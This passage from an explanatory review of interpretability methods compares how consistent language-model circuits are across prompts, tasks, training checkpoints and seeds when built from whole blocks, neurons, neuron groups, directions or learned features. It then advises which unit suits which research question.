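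Smaller circuits are a better guide to what a sweep over single blocks might find. When Li and Subramani listed only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. In Gemma 2 2B, it was about two MLP blocks, which the other tasks' circuits almost never included. They also compared circuits in pairs and ablated the components that only one of the two contained. Ablating those exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. A small group of blocks can therefore be specific to a task, but addition seems to be unusual.

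In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits share 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Circuits of the same sizes with randomly chosen blocks would share only about three blocks, so size alone can't explain the overlap. Li and Subramani suggest that shared blocks do general work, such as turning tokens into a useful representation, but they analysed only the three shared heads. One is an attention sink that gives 76% of its attention to the first token. The other two attend to different parts of the prompt in different tasks.

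The scoring method also has a large influence on which components end up in a circuit. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP component circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Directly ablating whole blocks avoids this uncertainty.

### Rankings that change on the same prompt

Neuron rankings can vary even when the prompt stays the same. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 models that get stuck repeating an entry when asked for long lists. For example, when asked for the 88 constellations, the E2B model gave "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88.

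For each model, the researchers took one output that got stuck repeating itself. They zeroed the attention or MLP output of each layer in turn to find where this most affected the probability of the next repeated token. They ranked the neurons in promising layers by activation times gradient, then permanently changed the output weights of top-ranked neurons and counted how often the edited model still got stuck.

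Neuron rankings from different outputs to the same prompt had an average rank correlation of 0.056 in the E4B model and 0.122 in the 31B model. The average overlap between the top 100 neurons was 0.097 and 0.205, respectively. Across six looping outputs per model, the layer with the strongest ablation effect never matched the one originally selected, so a block-level result from one output can be as unstable as a list of neurons. This is compatible with the high reuse Li and Subramani found, since it is much easier for two examples to share most of their top 10% of components than to have the same strongest layer.

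Some edits based on these unstable rankings still worked. Zeroing three neurons in layer 18 of the E4B model reduced loops from 18 to 2 in 96 new outputs, and none of five random sets of three neurons from that layer did as well. Zeroing 1,062 neurons in layer 36 of the 31B model reduced loops from 13 to 3. All the loops in these tests occurred on rewordings of the original prompts, so the edits may not work as well on other kinds of request.

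The single-neuron edit generalized less well. Reversing the sign of one neuron in E2B eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 outputs used to choose the edit. On 96 new outputs, it prevented 5 of the 6 original loops but caused 3 others, leaving 4.

### How a few neurons can be enough

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* provides better evidence that a small set can account for a behaviour. Its main test uses subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper averages each neuron's RelP score over 300 sentence pairs, keeps the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit $C$, and sets the rest to their mean activations on 40 new pairs. It measures the result by

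$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference between the two verb forms, $M$ is the intact model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit under study at its mean. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula after ablating the circuit and keeping everything else.

With about 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two, faithfulness was close to 1 and completeness close to 0. If other neurons could have taken over from these 200, the model would still have preferred the right verb without them, and completeness would have been higher. Circuits made from coordinates of the block's *output* had to be about 100 times as large.

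The paper also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Of the 257 neurons with high scores, the researchers picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing the name of a capital. They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor chosen between −4 and 4. This changed the top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that fitted their supposed roles. For example, suppressing the Texas group led the model to name capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single neuron in layer 23 could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

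A small set like this can exist even if rankings barely agree. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, of which 20 are important on every example, and the scores of the other 9,980 are noise. The rankings from two examples would then have a correlation below 0.01, because noise determines almost every position. Their top-100 lists would share about 21 neurons, the 20 important ones and roughly one by chance. This overlap of 0.21 is close to the 0.205 that Lazaridis and colleagues measured in the 31B model. Their figures are therefore compatible with a small stable set but don't show that one exists. Comparing shorter lists would help to settle this, since the top 20 would match exactly in this example.

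Li and Subramani's results show a similar pattern. In Gemma 2 2B, each example's list has about 24,000 neurons, but the average task circuit has only 2,242, less than 1% of the model's neurons. Zeroing these circuits removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of it on CopyColors and the two ARC tasks. Much of each list must have been unnecessary for those effects. But shortening the lists doesn't make them consistent. When each list is limited to 1% of the model's neurons, or about 2,400, the circuit for the hard ARC questions has about 37 neurons, so it can cover at most 2% of a list.

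The two studies also handle examples differently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* averages scores across examples before ranking the neurons, which removes much of the noise from individual prompts, whereas Li and Subramani rank the neurons separately for each example. The tasks differ too. Verb agreement always depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, but an ARC question could be about magnets or photosynthesis, and the neurons that matter probably change with the topic.

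In another experiment, Li and Subramani found this kind of variation in the indirect-object task, using learned features, which are directions that a separate network finds in the model's activations. Zeroing the 256 features that appeared in at least half of the examples' lists left accuracy at 100%. Zeroing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. Keeping only the consistent features would therefore have excluded the ones that select the name.

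Neurons can also be redundant. Zeroing the three neurons in layer 10 of E2B that most promoted repetition reduced the number of looping outputs from 13 to 4 out of 128. The four that still looped got stuck on different constellations, and Lazaridis and colleagues infer that other neurons in the layer can sustain the same failure. So two rankings could identify different sets of neurons that each have a real effect.

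### Whether block-level findings last through training

If neuron lists go out of date, it matters whether findings about blocks last longer. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked attention heads and MLP blocks in OLMo-7B at 40 checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 200,000, and in the final model. They worked backwards from each predicted token and kept the components whose contributions exceeded a threshold, without ablating anything.

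Their 160 facts covered ten relations, such as a country's capital or a film's director. They called a component general if it contributed to predictions throughout the sentence. Other components contributed only to predicting names, the answers for one relation, or the answer for a single fact.

All 32 MLP blocks took part in producing the answers, and most remained general. Some specialised in one relation around steps 35,000 to 40,000, but specialised blocks usually became general again. Attention changed much more, and the number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. The heads specialised for single facts in the final model overlapped by only 0.2 with those at the previous checkpoint studied, though that checkpoint was about 450,000 steps earlier.

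Hakimi and colleagues warn that their high threshold for MLP blocks may exaggerate how general the blocks are. The size of the blocks may have the same effect, because each contains thousands of neurons, and their combined output may contribute to almost every token even if each neuron is specialised. A block could therefore keep a general role while its neurons change a great deal. Wang and colleagues found high turnover among factual neurons in OLMo-7B, but the two studies used different facts and measures, so they don't show that the blocks' effects stayed constant while those neurons changed.

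Component circuits can also become less consistent during training. Li and Subramani examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, which trained on about four trillion tokens. They used a stricter circuit, limited to components in at least 95% of the examples' lists. Reuse was 44% to 67% within the first 32 billion tokens, but fell to between 0% and 26% for most of the remaining training. The model was near chance on addition, ARC and CopyColors for most of training, so the high early values may reflect similar processing of all the prompts rather than a well-formed circuit.

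The result for necessity is clearer on the indirect-object task, where a circuit drawn from the top 30% of components had a necessity of 50% to 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main training stage. After a final stage on selected data, this fell to between 9% and 13%. Li and Subramani chose a new circuit at each checkpoint, so these numbers measure how much the model depended on its current circuit, not on one fixed set of components.

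*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) has a more optimistic title. But conclusions about how a model does a task can be consistent even if the components that carry out each step change.

Sums also appear to be more stable than their parts across separate training runs. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models from up to 50 seeds and matched each attention head with the most similar one in the same layer of another model. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of matched heads' attention patterns fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have some similarity, and 0.70 may overstate the agreement. The residual stream, which combines the outputs of all components, was relatively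 stable. However, these similarity measurements don't show that ablations would have similar effects.

None of these studies combines block ablations with neuron sets from the same training run. Wilam and Yao and colleagues followed neurons through many checkpoints, and the missing block results could be obtained by ablating each block in turn on the same checkpoints and prompts. At each checkpoint, a researcher would record the drop from ablating each block, the most influential neurons inside it, and the effect of ablating the neurons chosen at earlier checkpoints.

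### A steady drop with a different mechanism

Even if ablating the block caused the same drop in performance throughout such a study, the mechanism could have changed. The computation may have shifted between neurons within the block, or the block's role itself may have changed.

In the two-block toy model, block 2 multiplies $x$ by $h$ and writes $3x$ to the answer channel. Suppose that later in training, a new block placed before block 2 learns to compute the product and write it to a spare channel, so block 2 only copies it to the answer channel. Zeroing block 2 lowers the margin by 3 both before and after this change, even though block 2 no longer computes the product. Zeroing the new block reveals the change, because this now also lowers the margin by 3.

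Conversely, if a later block becomes a backup, as in the self-repair example, the drop for block 2 falls from 3 to 1 even though nothing inside block 2 has changed. A block's drop therefore measures how much the model depends on its output at that checkpoint. Checking whether the block still computes the answer requires repeating the tests that relate its input to its output.

### Groups, directions and learned features

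Groups of neurons are the simplest unit between a block and a neuron. A researcher can choose a group by averaging neurons' scores over many examples, then ablate the whole group, so the exact ranking of the neurons doesn't matter. The group can be small. In four of six cases, silencing 32 neurons had nearly the same effect as silencing the whole block.

Averaging scores across prompts can give a low score to a neuron that is vital for only one of them. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore tried combining the top neurons from two prompts in the 31B model. This left no loops in 64 outputs, compared with one when neurons were ranked by summed scores, but the test was too small to show which method is better.

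In mixture-of-experts models, the experts are ready-made groups of neurons, but they need the same controls as any other group. Lazaridis and colleagues disabled three experts, out of 3,840, that the 26B Gemma 4 model used more often once it was looping. Loops fell from 9 to 6 in 96 new outputs, a reduction no better than that from disabling random experts in the same layers.

**Directions** avoid the question of which neurons produced an output. Let $d$ be a vector of length 1 in the space of the block's output $m$, and $\mu$ the block's mean output. Mean ablation of that direction is

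$$m' = m - \big((m - \mu)\cdot d\big)\,d.$$

Mean-ablating a direction $d$ in the block's output $m$ fixes the component along $d$ at its average and leaves everything orthogonal to $d$ unchanged. Renumbering or rescaling the neurons doesn't change $m$, so it doesn't affect this ablation. For example, $d$ could be the direction of the difference between the block's mean outputs on singular and plural subjects.

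The choice of prompts still affects $d$, and the direction may capture some other difference between the prompts. A direction from one seed has no fixed counterpart in another, because separately trained models need not use the same coordinates in their residual streams. Within one training run, comparing $d$ across checkpoints would show whether later layers still receive the information in the same form. Li and Subramani note that their findings about overlapping components apply less directly to interventions on directions.

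**Learned features** usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild an activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on Gemma 2 2B with published dictionaries for its residual stream. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of that difference came from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Dictionaries four times as large did not improve reuse in the three tasks tested.

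Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, with 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. The selection rule explains much of this difference. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of all neurons, but only the top 10% of the features whose activation differed between the clean and corrupted prompts. This left roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features per example, compared with about 24,000 neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that neuron circuits needed to be no larger than feature circuits once it used RelP.

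Features have other drawbacks. The dictionaries left between 6% and 53% of the variance in the residual stream unexplained, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani kept this remainder fixed during ablations, so any task information in it survived. Finding a feature in the residual stream also doesn't show which block wrote it. Transcoders, which imitate an MLP block's computation with sparse features, would keep each feature tied to its block. Both methods need a separate network for each layer, and following features through training could require new networks at each checkpoint.

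### Which unit for which question

Ablating whole blocks is useful for studying which layers a behaviour needs, whether pruning a layer would harm it, or whether its dependence on a layer changes during training. The experiment should cover many examples and include other tasks, because a block that consistently matters for the behaviour may matter for every task.

A group of neurons is a better choice for finding what separates one task from another within a single checkpoint. The neurons should be selected using scores averaged over many prompts, then tested by ablating the group on new prompts and comparing the effect with that of ablating random groups from the same layers. A direction is more suitable for studying what information a block sends onwards, especially whether that information stays the same while the block's neurons change. The direction needs to be tested on prompts other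 than those used to define it.

Individual neurons and features are most useful for explaining a particular answer, such as why the model named Austin, where it doesn't matter if the list applies only to that prompt. To edit the model, the neurons must also work on new prompts, and the E2B result shows that an edit that looks perfect on the original prompts can easily fail on new ones.
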